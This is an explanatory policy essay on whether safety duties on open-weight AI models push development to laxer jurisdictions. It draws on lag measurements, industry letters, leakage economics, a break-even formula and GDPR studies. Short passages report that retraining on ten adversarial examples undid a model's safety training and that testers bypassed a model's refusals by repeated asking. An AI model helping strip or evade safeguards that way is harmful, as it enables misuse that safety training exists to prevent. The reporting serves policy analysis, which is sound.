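# Does safety regulation of open AI models move development to less careful jurisdictions?

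## Open models, safety mandates and the relocation argument

The relocation argument against safety regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is that when a country or state puts safety duties on open models, which anyone can download and run, development moves to less careful places, and the world ends up less safe than it would have been without the duties. Technology companies have put versions of this argument to the governments of the United States, California and the United Kingdom, and there is also an academic version. Because the argument is about consequences, whether it is right depends on how much a duty burdens developers, how they respond, and who takes the place of those who leave.

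### What an open model is

An AI model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training. The developer can keep this file on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude, so that customers never hold a copy. If the developer publishes the file, anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and modify it. A model released this way is called an open model, or open-weight model.

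"Open model" is a looser term than "open source". In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include training data and code as well as weights. Few prominent models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the usual definition requires. For safety, though, the weights matter most. Gomes (2026) stresses in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that they let a third party run and retrain a model without continuing to depend on the company that made it.

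A company that hosts its model can monitor for misuse, ban customers, fix safeguards that users have bypassed, or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls once it publishes the model, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). People copy the file, share it and run it on private machines that nobody monitors. Taking down the original download page does not remove these copies.

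Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often train the refusals away. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which retraining a model on ten adversarial examples, for less than $0.20, undid its safety training. The researchers used OpenAI's retraining service, so the weakness extends to hosted models that customers can retrain, though a host can close such a service once it learns of the problem. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

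Someone in California can download an open model made in Beijing as easily as one made nearby. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked, and developers soon built many derivatives from them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the leak to show how quickly a controlled system escapes. By 2025 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public ones, according to Gomes. A law therefore has the most influence on an open model before its release, and only over developers whom the courts can reach.

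Openness also has benefits. AISI points out that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a particular task and rely on a version that no provider will change or retire. Some safety research, including some of the institute's own, needs access to the weights.

### Filing, evaluation and approval

Safety regulations vary widely in how much they require of developers. Under a filing duty, a developer must register a model or submit documents about it to an authority, but can proceed without waiting for permission. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is among these lighter rules. *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by the law firm O'Melveny, describes new safety and disclosure requirements for developers of the most advanced models.

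An evaluation duty requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or failures, or to have an outsider test it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI include one, a security assessment.

An approval duty requires a developer to get permission before release. An American drug maker, for example, cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Abiri gives a median review time of about 9.9 months in recent years, down from 26.6 months before Congress began reforming the process in 1992.

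Required tests and required approvals can be hard to tell apart in practice. According to Abiri, the Chinese search company Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while officials completed the security assessment. A test whose result a company must wait for is close to an approval. The distinction still matters, because a six-month delay gives a developer a much stronger reason to leave than a few days of paperwork does. People who warn against "restrictions" on open models often do not specify which kind they mean.

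### Who leads in open models

Whether a foreign release could replace a missing domestic one depends on who can build good open models. As of December 2026, the best come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka, measures how far open models trail closed ones. It takes an open model's score on a general capability index and counts back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

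These figures grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag has not followed a steady trend. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. The lag behind the true frontier is probably longer, because closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

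Other measurements broadly agree. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag on its general index at four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public scores may therefore somewhat overstate open models' abilities.

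For safety, the gap between open and closed models in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity abilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, that summer and estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests on different models, so Epoch AI's later, higher estimate does not show that the gap has widened. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without the safeguards.

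### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the relocation argument needs five premises.

1. The duty is costly enough to change behaviour. Fees, staff time, delay and legal liability all count as costs. A developer who finds them too high may choose relocation, which means moving its legal seat, staff or development work to another jurisdiction. It may instead choose exit (it stops supplying the market or shuts the product down) or withholding (it stays, but keeps the weights private or keeps the model out of one territory).
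2. Moving escapes the duty. A developer can escape a place-based rule, which binds those who develop or have an establishment in a territory. A market-based rule binds anyone who supplies the territory's market, wherever they are, so a developer who moves away and goes on supplying that market remains bound.
3. Foreign releases replace what the home country loses. The displacement rate is the share of lost home releases that additional releases abroad replace. "Additional" is an important word, because a foreign model that would have appeared anyway replaces nothing.
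4. Those releases are more hazardous. Relative hazard is the expected harm of a replacement release abroad, divided by that of the unregulated home release it replaces. The premise puts this ratio above one.
5. Their harm reaches the home country.

The conclusion is that the duty lowers net safety: counting effects at home and abroad, it raises expected harm worldwide.

The third and fourth premises are matters of degree, and the conclusion holds only if their combined effect is large enough. If foreign developers replace only a few of the lost releases, each replacement has to be much worse for the world as a whole to become less safe.

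The fifth premise has a more political function. The worldwide conclusion could in principle do without it, because harm in any country counts towards net safety. But legislators answer to their own residents, and a home government might still think the duty was good for its voters if the harm stayed abroad. It loses that justification if the harm comes back through downloaded models.

In another version of the argument, no developer moves. The duty slows domestic developers, and their users switch to foreign rivals that the law never covered. This version does not need the second premise, but the effect on safety could be much the same. Companies often mean this version, though both they and their critics tend to describe it as developers leaving.

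### Who makes it, and in what words

The most prominent recent statement of the relocation argument is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, 2026. Its first 25 signatories, who included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". That clause is the letter's entire relocation argument. The signatories named no destination, gave no example of a developer who had left and did not distinguish filing requirements from approval requirements. They conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that a wide community of researchers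 finds flaws a closed developer might miss. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, according to the updated list in Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models after the release of Kimi K3. This was an unusual occasion for a warning about innovation going abroad, because the ban would have kept foreign models out of the United States rather than imposed a safety duty on American developers. In September, Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

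Forlini also doubts that the signatories acted on principle alone. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and the spread of those models makes it less dependent on a few large customers that are starting to design their own chips. Replit builds its coding product on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, openly welcomed the price pressure from Chinese models. OpenAI may worry about officials deciding which models a company can offer, since the administration effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June.

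Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective, but he wanted stronger safety testing for all models, open and closed. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it has a stake too. Interests like these are a good reason to want evidence from outside the companies making the predictions, though they do not make the predictions false.

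OpenAI had been more specific the year before, in a March 2025 submission to the White House science office. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, listed among China's advantages its ability to benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". He reasoned that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden falls only on the American companies. Nobody relocates in this account, although regulatory arbitrage usually means moving to a place with lighter rules. Abiri summarises the submission as a warning that arbitrage will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, which is a stronger claim than Lehane made. The submission does offer some support for the fourth premise, because Lehane asserted that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more readily produce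 instructions for identity fraud and intellectual property theft. OpenAI wanted relief from the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

Two later documents address relocation more directly. In one, an April 2025 response to a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI said that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models" based partly on ease of compliance, and predicted that investment and talent would follow (quoted in Abiri). However, OpenAI was discussing copyright rather than safety rules, and a company may train a model in one place and release it from another.

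In an August letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) urged him to protect smaller developers from "a liability regime that pushes them out of California", and repeated that Chinese companies would benefit from burdens on their American competitors. A start-up that leaves California may move no further than a neighbouring state. In the same letter OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency, and noted that it had recently announced it would sign the European code. OpenAI was objecting to duplicate and inconsistent duties at least as much as to safety duties themselves.

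Companies also threaten to relocate for reasons other than safety regulation. Abiri quotes Anthropic's March 2025 warning that an energy shortage might force American developers to move overseas. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up organisation, 43% of founders were considering moving their headquarters out of the country. The survey also reported complaints about shortages of talent and of capital for growing firms.

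Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes an academic version of the relocation argument, writing that restricting access to open models "may displace risks rather than reduce them". Gomes argues that users, rather than developers, move when they are cut off from open models, turning to unauthorised tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation, where auditors see less. The evidence comes largely from American export controls on chips, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. An export ban is far more restrictive than a duty to file or to test, so this evidence is only loosely comparable. Gomes still favours safeguards for open models, proposing to build them into the hardware that runs the models, and predicts less displacement where governments pair a restriction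 with monitored, subsidised access.

### The opposing case

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes the broader belief behind many of these warnings, that a country must give up safety rules to win a race for AI. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers appreciably, and that arriving first adds more security than the haste takes away.

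Abiri argues against a lasting lead by citing measurements of how fast China caught up. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri's explanation is that costs fall quickly, researchers change employers and countries, and much of the work is open. However, this evidence also supports the relocation argument. If foreign developers can match a model within months, they are also well placed to replace one that a home developer never releases, as the third premise requires.

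The second assumption is close to the first premise, that duties are costly. Abiri replies that well-designed rules cost little and sometimes save time, citing the shorter drug reviews and examples from environmental and financial regulation. IBM, for instance, reported that common standards for documenting where data comes from cut its clearance time for third-party data by 58%. Abiri follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in attributing Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy.

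The evidence on AI itself is weaker. IBM was describing its own internal programme. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence on AI regulation because 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey asked about digital assets. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

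Abiri thinks deregulation makes countries less secure, contrary to the last assumption. In Abiri's view, it would at first leave cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation unchecked, later put the means to make biological weapons within reach of modestly funded groups, and eventually lead developers to rush out systems that nobody can control. If a rival acquires the same abilities a few months later, it also acquires the same dangers, so the country that dropped its rules has accepted permanent risk for a brief advantage. Each government that deregulates also makes it easier for others to justify doing the same.

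## How to measure whether a rule moves risk abroad

A company that warns that a rule will drive development away could mean several things, with different effects on safety. The risk stays the same if a developer moves its headquarters to another country and releases the same model after the same tests, but it falls if the developer cancels a dangerous model and nobody else builds a similar one. Anyone measuring displacement has to separate these responses first.

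### What developers and users can do

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government makes a rule, companies comply or evade it, the government enforces harder or tolerates the evasion, and some companies eventually leave the market. That last step is too broad for the relocation argument, because a company can withdraw its product, legal seat and staff separately.

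A developer complies if it carries out the duty and keeps supplying the market, but it is not always clear who has complied. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The European Union's AI Act waives some requirements for open general-purpose models, except those it classes as posing systemic risk. A developer could publish its model's weights to qualify for the waiver but leave out the safety classifiers that should accompany them. The developer would have stayed and broken no law, but the public would be little safer. The duty would also have led to an extra open release at home, the opposite of what the relocation argument predicts.

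Some developers never enter a market or never start a company, which is easy to miss because nobody announces it. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) cites a study of American cement makers after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Their running costs did not change, but certification and testing raised the cost of building a new plant by $5 million to $10 million, which discouraged newcomers while giving existing firms little reason to leave. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have postponed or skipped European launches of their newest AI models and blamed unclear law. During a delay, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is complying slowly or withholding the model permanently.

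A company can exit a market without relocating. Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, report that Pornhub blocked all visitors in most of those states but stayed open in Louisiana, where an outside company checks ages. Pornhub's parent company is based in Canada, but suppose it also had an office in one of the blocked states and kept it open. Counting its customers there would reveal an exit that counting its employees would miss.

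Exit and withholding are harder to tell apart when an AI developer publishes the weights of one model but keeps its successor on its own servers. This is withholding, because the old weights stay online and the company has not moved. It may make the public safer, since the developer can monitor a hosted model.

A company can move its legal seat abroad while its engineers stay, move the work and keep its seat, or move both. Bitcoin miners had to ship their machines when they left China, but an AI developer can train on rented computers abroad without moving any staff. According to Yew and colleagues, the AI Act gives developers a reason to do this, because it requires those who make general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer that trains abroad for this reason moves the computation but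 not the people who decide how carefully to test the model.

Users can also switch to an existing foreign model even if no developer moves, and the displacement rate does not capture this. If a firm adopts a Chinese model in the month a safety duty takes effect, and the model has also just become cheaper, the date alone cannot show whether the duty or the price caused the switch.

### Place-based and market-based rules

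Moving lets a developer escape a place-based rule but not a market-based one. If California required tests from anyone who trains a large model in the state, a developer could avoid them by training the model in Nevada. If it instead required tests from anyone who offers such a model to Californians, the developer would have to give up its Californian customers to avoid them.

Actual laws often combine the two. The AI Act is mostly market-based: it covers systems that a provider places on the EU market, or whose output people use in the EU, wherever the provider is. But for businesses that deploy AI systems, coverage also depends on whether they have an establishment in the EU. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could run its system elsewhere, show the output to an employee outside the EU, and argue that only the employee's decision reached the EU. They present this as a hypothesis because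 the law is new and they found little documented avoidance of it. Google made a similar argument in Illinois, claiming that the state's biometric privacy law did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from the state.

A market-based rule also depends on enforcement, so it binds a foreign developer only if that developer still wants something from the market. XVideos and XNXX, two heavily visited pornographic sites with a Czech parent company, ignored the American age-verification laws and kept operating. A foreign developer of open models could do the same if it had no office, assets or paying customers in the regulating country. People could also keep sharing its models' weights even if a court blocked the original download page.

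### Race to the bottom, or to the top

The race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that when one place regulates more strictly than others, businesses go where rules are lightest, so governments weaken their rules to keep them. According to the introduction to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a volume of essays on globalisation and regulation, virtually all scholars who have examined this claim dispute it. Popular opinion tends to assume that it is true.

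The rival prediction is that strict rules spread, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect. California is a large market with strict consumer and environmental rules, so manufacturers that want to sell there must meet its standards. Many then meet those standards everywhere, because running one production line is cheaper than running two. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argues that the European Union does the same on a global scale, which she calls the Brussels effect. Companies apply European rules worldwide by choice (the de facto effect), then lobby their own governments to adopt the rules so that domestic rivals bear the same costs (the de jure effect).

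Bradford sets five conditions for companies to follow one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate something that cannot easily move. Consumers stay in Europe, for example, but a tax on financial transactions could send trading elsewhere. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to keep different standards for different markets. If any condition fails, companies don't extend the rules to other markets. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so a European directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals barely affected them. Korean and Japanese carmakers, which had large European sales, adjusted to it.

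Statistical studies support the theory only in part. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with strict car emission standards spreading to developing countries through their exports. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined American states' spending on reducing all kinds of pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The two results are compatible because a car has to meet the standards of the place where its buyer lives, but those standards don't cover pollution from factories elsewhere.

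*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's planned AI Act would probably spread in both forms, especially through large American technology companies. But in 2025 Lancieri and colleagues thought this unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments had come to treat AI as a matter of economic sovereignty and geopolitical rivalry.

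Open models fit Bradford's conditions unevenly. A developer usually publishes one set of weights for the whole world, so if one country requires a test, users everywhere benefit from it and from any fix that follows. But the developer can file paperwork in one country without filing it in others. Market size also gives a government less leverage than usual, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn little in any one country and so lose little by leaving.

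### Leakage

Environmental economists have spent decades studying a similar argument, known as the pollution haven hypothesis, that strict environmental rules raise costs and push dirty production to places with lax rules. They call the resulting increase in pollution abroad leakage. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so leakage can cancel some or all of the reduction at home. An open model that anyone can download is more like carbon dioxide than local smog, because the harm it can do depends little on where it was released.

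*Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk* (Fowlie and Reguant, 2018) expresses leakage as the growth in foreign production caused by the domestic rule, multiplied by the pollution from each unit of that production. These two factors correspond to the displacement rate and the relative hazard. Both are hard to measure, so governments often substitute figures that are easier to obtain. They use the emissions of domestic factories in place of those of foreign factories, and an industry's exposure to trade in place of the growth in foreign production.

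Leakage also depends on which foreign producers expand because of the rule, and they may be dirtier or cleaner than their country's average. Similarly, the relative hazard of open models depends on which developer would fill the gap, so the safety record of Chinese developers as a group is only a rough guide. Estimates of how strongly production responds also vary widely. For ethyl alcohol, one method implied that imports change by about 14% when costs change by 1%, while most estimates from another method were between 3% and 5%.

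Despite these difficulties, studies of past environmental rules have produced fairly consistent results. In their 2017 review, Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that such rules can have statistically significant adverse effects on trade, jobs, productivity and plant location in the short run, particularly in industries that pollute heavily or use much energy. These effects were small compared with general trends in production. The rules also encouraged firms to invent cleaner technologies, but the gains did not cover the regulated firms' costs. The OECD, in *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, reports that Europe's carbon market cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, with either insignificant or positive effects on companies.

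These findings make it less likely that ordinary regulation causes mass departures, but complying with the rules studied often cost little. In 2005, American paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent about 1% of their turnover on complying with environmental rules, and the average for all manufacturing was 0.4%. A requirement that delayed an open model's release by six months could be a far heavier burden. A small AI team is also much cheaper to move than a factory.

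### The break-even condition

Simple arithmetic shows how hazardous foreign replacements must be before a duty does more harm than good. Let the expected harm from home releases without the duty equal 1. Four quantities then matter:

- s is the share of releases that continue under the duty.
- e is the proportion by which the duty cuts the harm of each continuing release.
- d is the displacement rate.
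- r is the relative hazard.

The continuing releases cause harm of s(1 − e). A share of 1 − s disappears, and foreign developers replace a fraction d of it with releases r times as hazardous, which adds (1 − s)dr. The duty improves net safety if the total is less than the original harm:

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)dr < 1

Subtracting s(1 − e) from both sides leaves (1 − s)dr < (1 − s) + se. Dividing by (1 − s)d then gives the condition for r:

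r < [1 + se/(1 − s)] / d

The right-hand side is the break-even relative hazard. If replacements are more hazardous than this, the duty makes the world less safe.

Suppose that without the duty there would be 100 releases, each causing one unit of harm. Suppose also that the duty cuts the harm of each release that continues by 20%, and that a foreign release replaces each one that doesn't. If 90 continue, they cause 72 units, and total harm returns to 100 if the ten replacements average 2.8 units each. If only 50 continue, they cause 40 units, and the 50 replacements need to average just 1.2. The more releases the duty displaces, the less harmful each replacement has to be to cancel the duty's benefit.

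| Share that continues (s) | Cut in harm (e) | Break-even r if d = 1 | Break-even r if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Any share below 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last row describes a duty that does not make the continuing releases safer. The break-even hazard is then 1/d, whatever share of developers stays. With full replacement (d = 1), any foreign release more hazardous than its home equivalent raises total harm. The share that leaves still determines the size of the increase. If replacements are twice as hazardous, total harm rises by 1% when 1% of releases leave and by 50% when half do. A filing duty would have no safety benefit if officials never read the documents and developers changed nothing in order to write them. It would have some benefit if having to report made a developer test more thoroughly.

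A stricter duty may raise e, the cut in harm per remaining release, but lower s, the share of releases that remain, so it does not necessarily reduce total harm more than a lighter one. For example, if every lost release is replaced by one that is 1.5 times as hazardous, a light duty that cuts harm per remaining release by 10% and keeps 95% of releases reduces total harm to 0.93 of its level without the duty. A heavy duty that cuts harm per remaining release by 50% but keeps only half of releases leaves total harm unchanged, at 1.00. These values illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for open models.

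### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is the good that models do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which examines export controls and cybersecurity, argues that defenders need access to advanced AI because their adversaries will not necessarily lose access to open models. If a duty removes a model that defenders would have used to find flaws in their own systems, more attacks may succeed, even if nobody abroad releases anything. Subtracting the harm a model prevents from the harm it causes could account for this, but the formula would no longer work if home releases as a whole prevented more harm than they caused, because the starting harm would be negative.

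Releases also differ in how much harm they cause, so s is better understood as the share of harm that stays rather than the share of releases. For example, the tenth of releases that leaves might have caused a third of the harm. The gap between the two shares depends partly on whether the duty drives away careless developers or only small ones. The harm from separate releases does not simply add up, because a release that duplicates what people can already download adds little. Ideally, e and r should reflect this added harm, which researchers call marginal risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), most research on open models does not evaluate marginal risk.

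The formula leaves out some possible benefits of the duty, since foreign developers may improve their models to meet a market-based rule and other governments may copy it. The formula also leaves out some risks, because it treats a withheld model as harmless, although its developer may still host it, and ignores users who switch to existing foreign models.

### Which evidence to trust

Surveys of intent are weak evidence for any of these quantities. The British founders who told Tech Nation that they were considering a move had not committed to one, and founders who want lighter rules have a reason to say they might leave. Surveys of behaviour are also limited. Gomes cites one in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited. It shows that some employees get around bans, but not how many would have used the tools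 without a ban. Announcements at least concern something a company has done, but the company chooses which reason to give, and it may find it easier to blame a regulation than to admit that a product was selling badly.

Counting releases before and after a rule takes effect avoids relying on what people say, but other things change over the same period. If a country published ten notable open models in the year before a duty and six in the year after, the duty might be responsible, but so might a chip shortage or a new Chinese model that made competing pointless. A control group of similar developers or places that the rule did not bind helps separate these causes. If their releases fell by the same proportion, the duty probably contributed little to the decline.

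*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2001) compared factories that faced stricter and looser oversight under the Clean Air Act. Oversight was stricter if a factory's county failed the federal standard for a pollutant the factory emitted. The study used 1.75 million observations of individual plants and accounted for trends in each industry and county. Between 1972 and 1987, the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the others, a substantial number but modest compared with the whole manufacturing sector.

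Comparing regulated places with the others can overstate how many factories a rule drove out, because displaced factories can end up in the control group. Suppose two counties have ten plants each. If a rule closes one plant in the first county, the gap between them is one. If that plant moves to the second county instead, the gap is two, nine against eleven, although the first county still lost only one plant. Becker and Henderson (1997), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, found this kind of displacement. In the later years of regulation, failing to meet the air quality standard cut the expected number of new polluting plants in a county by 40–50%, and activity shifted to counties that met it. Those counties were cleaner and had fewer people, so each displaced plant may well have done less harm there than it would have done at home, which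 would put the relative hazard below one despite the laxer rules.

The measured effect of a rule also depends on what researchers count. After Pornhub blocked a state, time spent on the site there fell by 54%, but time on all adult websites fell by only 8%. Brown and colleagues traced the difference with browsing records from about 550,000 American internet users, comparing states before and after a block with states that had none. Of every 100 hours previously spent on the leading adult sites, about 50 were already on sites that ignored the law. Another 30 continued on blocked or restricted sites, mostly, the researchers believe, through software that hides a user's location. Ten moved to sites that ignored the law, and ten stopped. About half of the 20 hours that the complying sites actually lost therefore went elsewhere, which is equivalent to a displacement rate of 0.5 for users. The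 panel contained only adults and missed private browsing, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, also used a control group, but worked from Google searches. They concluded that users shifted to searching for non-compliant sites or ways around the laws. Search data can show the direction of a shift, but not how much time people stopped spending on age-restricted sites altogether.

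Nobody has comparable records for open models. People run them on their own machines, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the difficulty of tracking their spread, use and effects among the main obstacles to managing their risks. Researchers can roughly estimate s, and perhaps d, by counting releases, but they have much less evidence for e and r. Even the counts involve only a few leading developers. If a market-based rule binds all of them at once, researchers have no unregulated group for comparison. Dechezleprêtre and Sato make the same point about environmental rules that treat every competitor alike.

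## Data protection: what the GDPR did to apps, investment and market share

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data. They need a legal basis for using it, which for websites and apps is usually the person's consent, and they may collect only what their purpose requires. People can ask to see, correct or erase their data. Organisations must also keep records of how they process data and report breaches to a regulator. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

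Whether the GDPR applies to a company depends mostly on where its customers are. According to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), a website based in the EU must comply wherever its visitors are, while a website based elsewhere must comply only if it targets people in the EU. A European company that moved abroad but kept its European customers would therefore escape only the duty to apply European rules to its customers elsewhere, such as those in Brazil.

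This wide reach also makes the law's effects hard to measure, since researchers struggle to find a group of companies that it left alone.

### Apps that vanished and apps that never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps used to disappear in a typical quarter, but about 600,000 did in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. Launches of new apps fell by 47.2% afterwards.

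The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. The researchers tried comparing EU developers with developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. Over the following year, 42.1% of the EU developers' apps disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in the other countries. We therefore can't tell whether the GDPR drove out apps worldwide or something else did.

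Janßen and colleagues attribute the fall in the number of apps on Google's store to the GDPR. Among apps that asked for access to sensitive information, such as a phone's contacts or location, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of apps that asked for none. In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) attribute the fall to Google's own actions instead. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018 and by another half a million before the end of April, before GDPR enforcement began. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no comparable drop. The number of apps there held steady in the first half of 2018, then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the third quarter.

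This is a serious objection to the exit figure, but not a decisive one. Kollnig and Binns had no records of what Google removed, and they date the purge to 2018 partly because the number of apps fell then, which is the drop they are trying to explain. Some developers did leave by choice. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. It seems safest to treat a third of all apps as an upper limit on the exit that the GDPR caused.

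The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because releases also halved on Apple's store. But a worldwide slowdown in app development would produce the same pattern, and the researchers cannot rule one out because they have no control group.

The apps that left had accounted for only 3.3% of app use on average, so users probably missed few of them. The apps that developers never launched may have mattered more. If success is random, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of successful ones, whereas developers who could predict success would respond to higher costs by dropping only the likely failures. Janßen and colleagues found something close to the random case. Use of the new apps, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45.3%, almost as much as entry itself. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by less, 40%, which suggests that developers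 could predict success to some extent.

From these results the researchers estimated that the GDPR would eventually cut consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%. The main version of their model removes apps at random and uses counts of user ratings as a proxy for actual use. One of the supporting results is also unreliable. Janßen and colleagues infer from a rise in average use per new app that apps became costlier to develop, but they put the rise at 48.9% in one place, 63.1% in another and about a quarter in a third. Kollnig and Binns add that app downloads grew by about 16% between the last quarters of 2017 and 2018. Downloads might have grown faster without the law, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a collapse in what apps offered.

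### Venture capital

Research on investment has a more natural comparison group, start-ups in the United States. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the US from July 2017 to September 2018. After enforcement began in May 2018, the number of European deals fell relative to the American number, and the average European deal raised 39.6% less. The effect was largest for start-ups up to three years old. But with only four months of data after enforcement began, the study could not distinguish a lasting decline from a pause while investors waited to see what regulators would do. Silicon Continent, a blog by a former member of the European Parliament, cites a larger fall from the article Jia, Jin and Wagman published in 2021.

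American start-ups are an imperfect control group. Many have European customers and so must follow the GDPR, which would make the measured effect too small. An investor who drops a German start-up for one in Texas raises investment in the control group, which makes Europe's loss look too large, just as a factory that relocates into the control group does.

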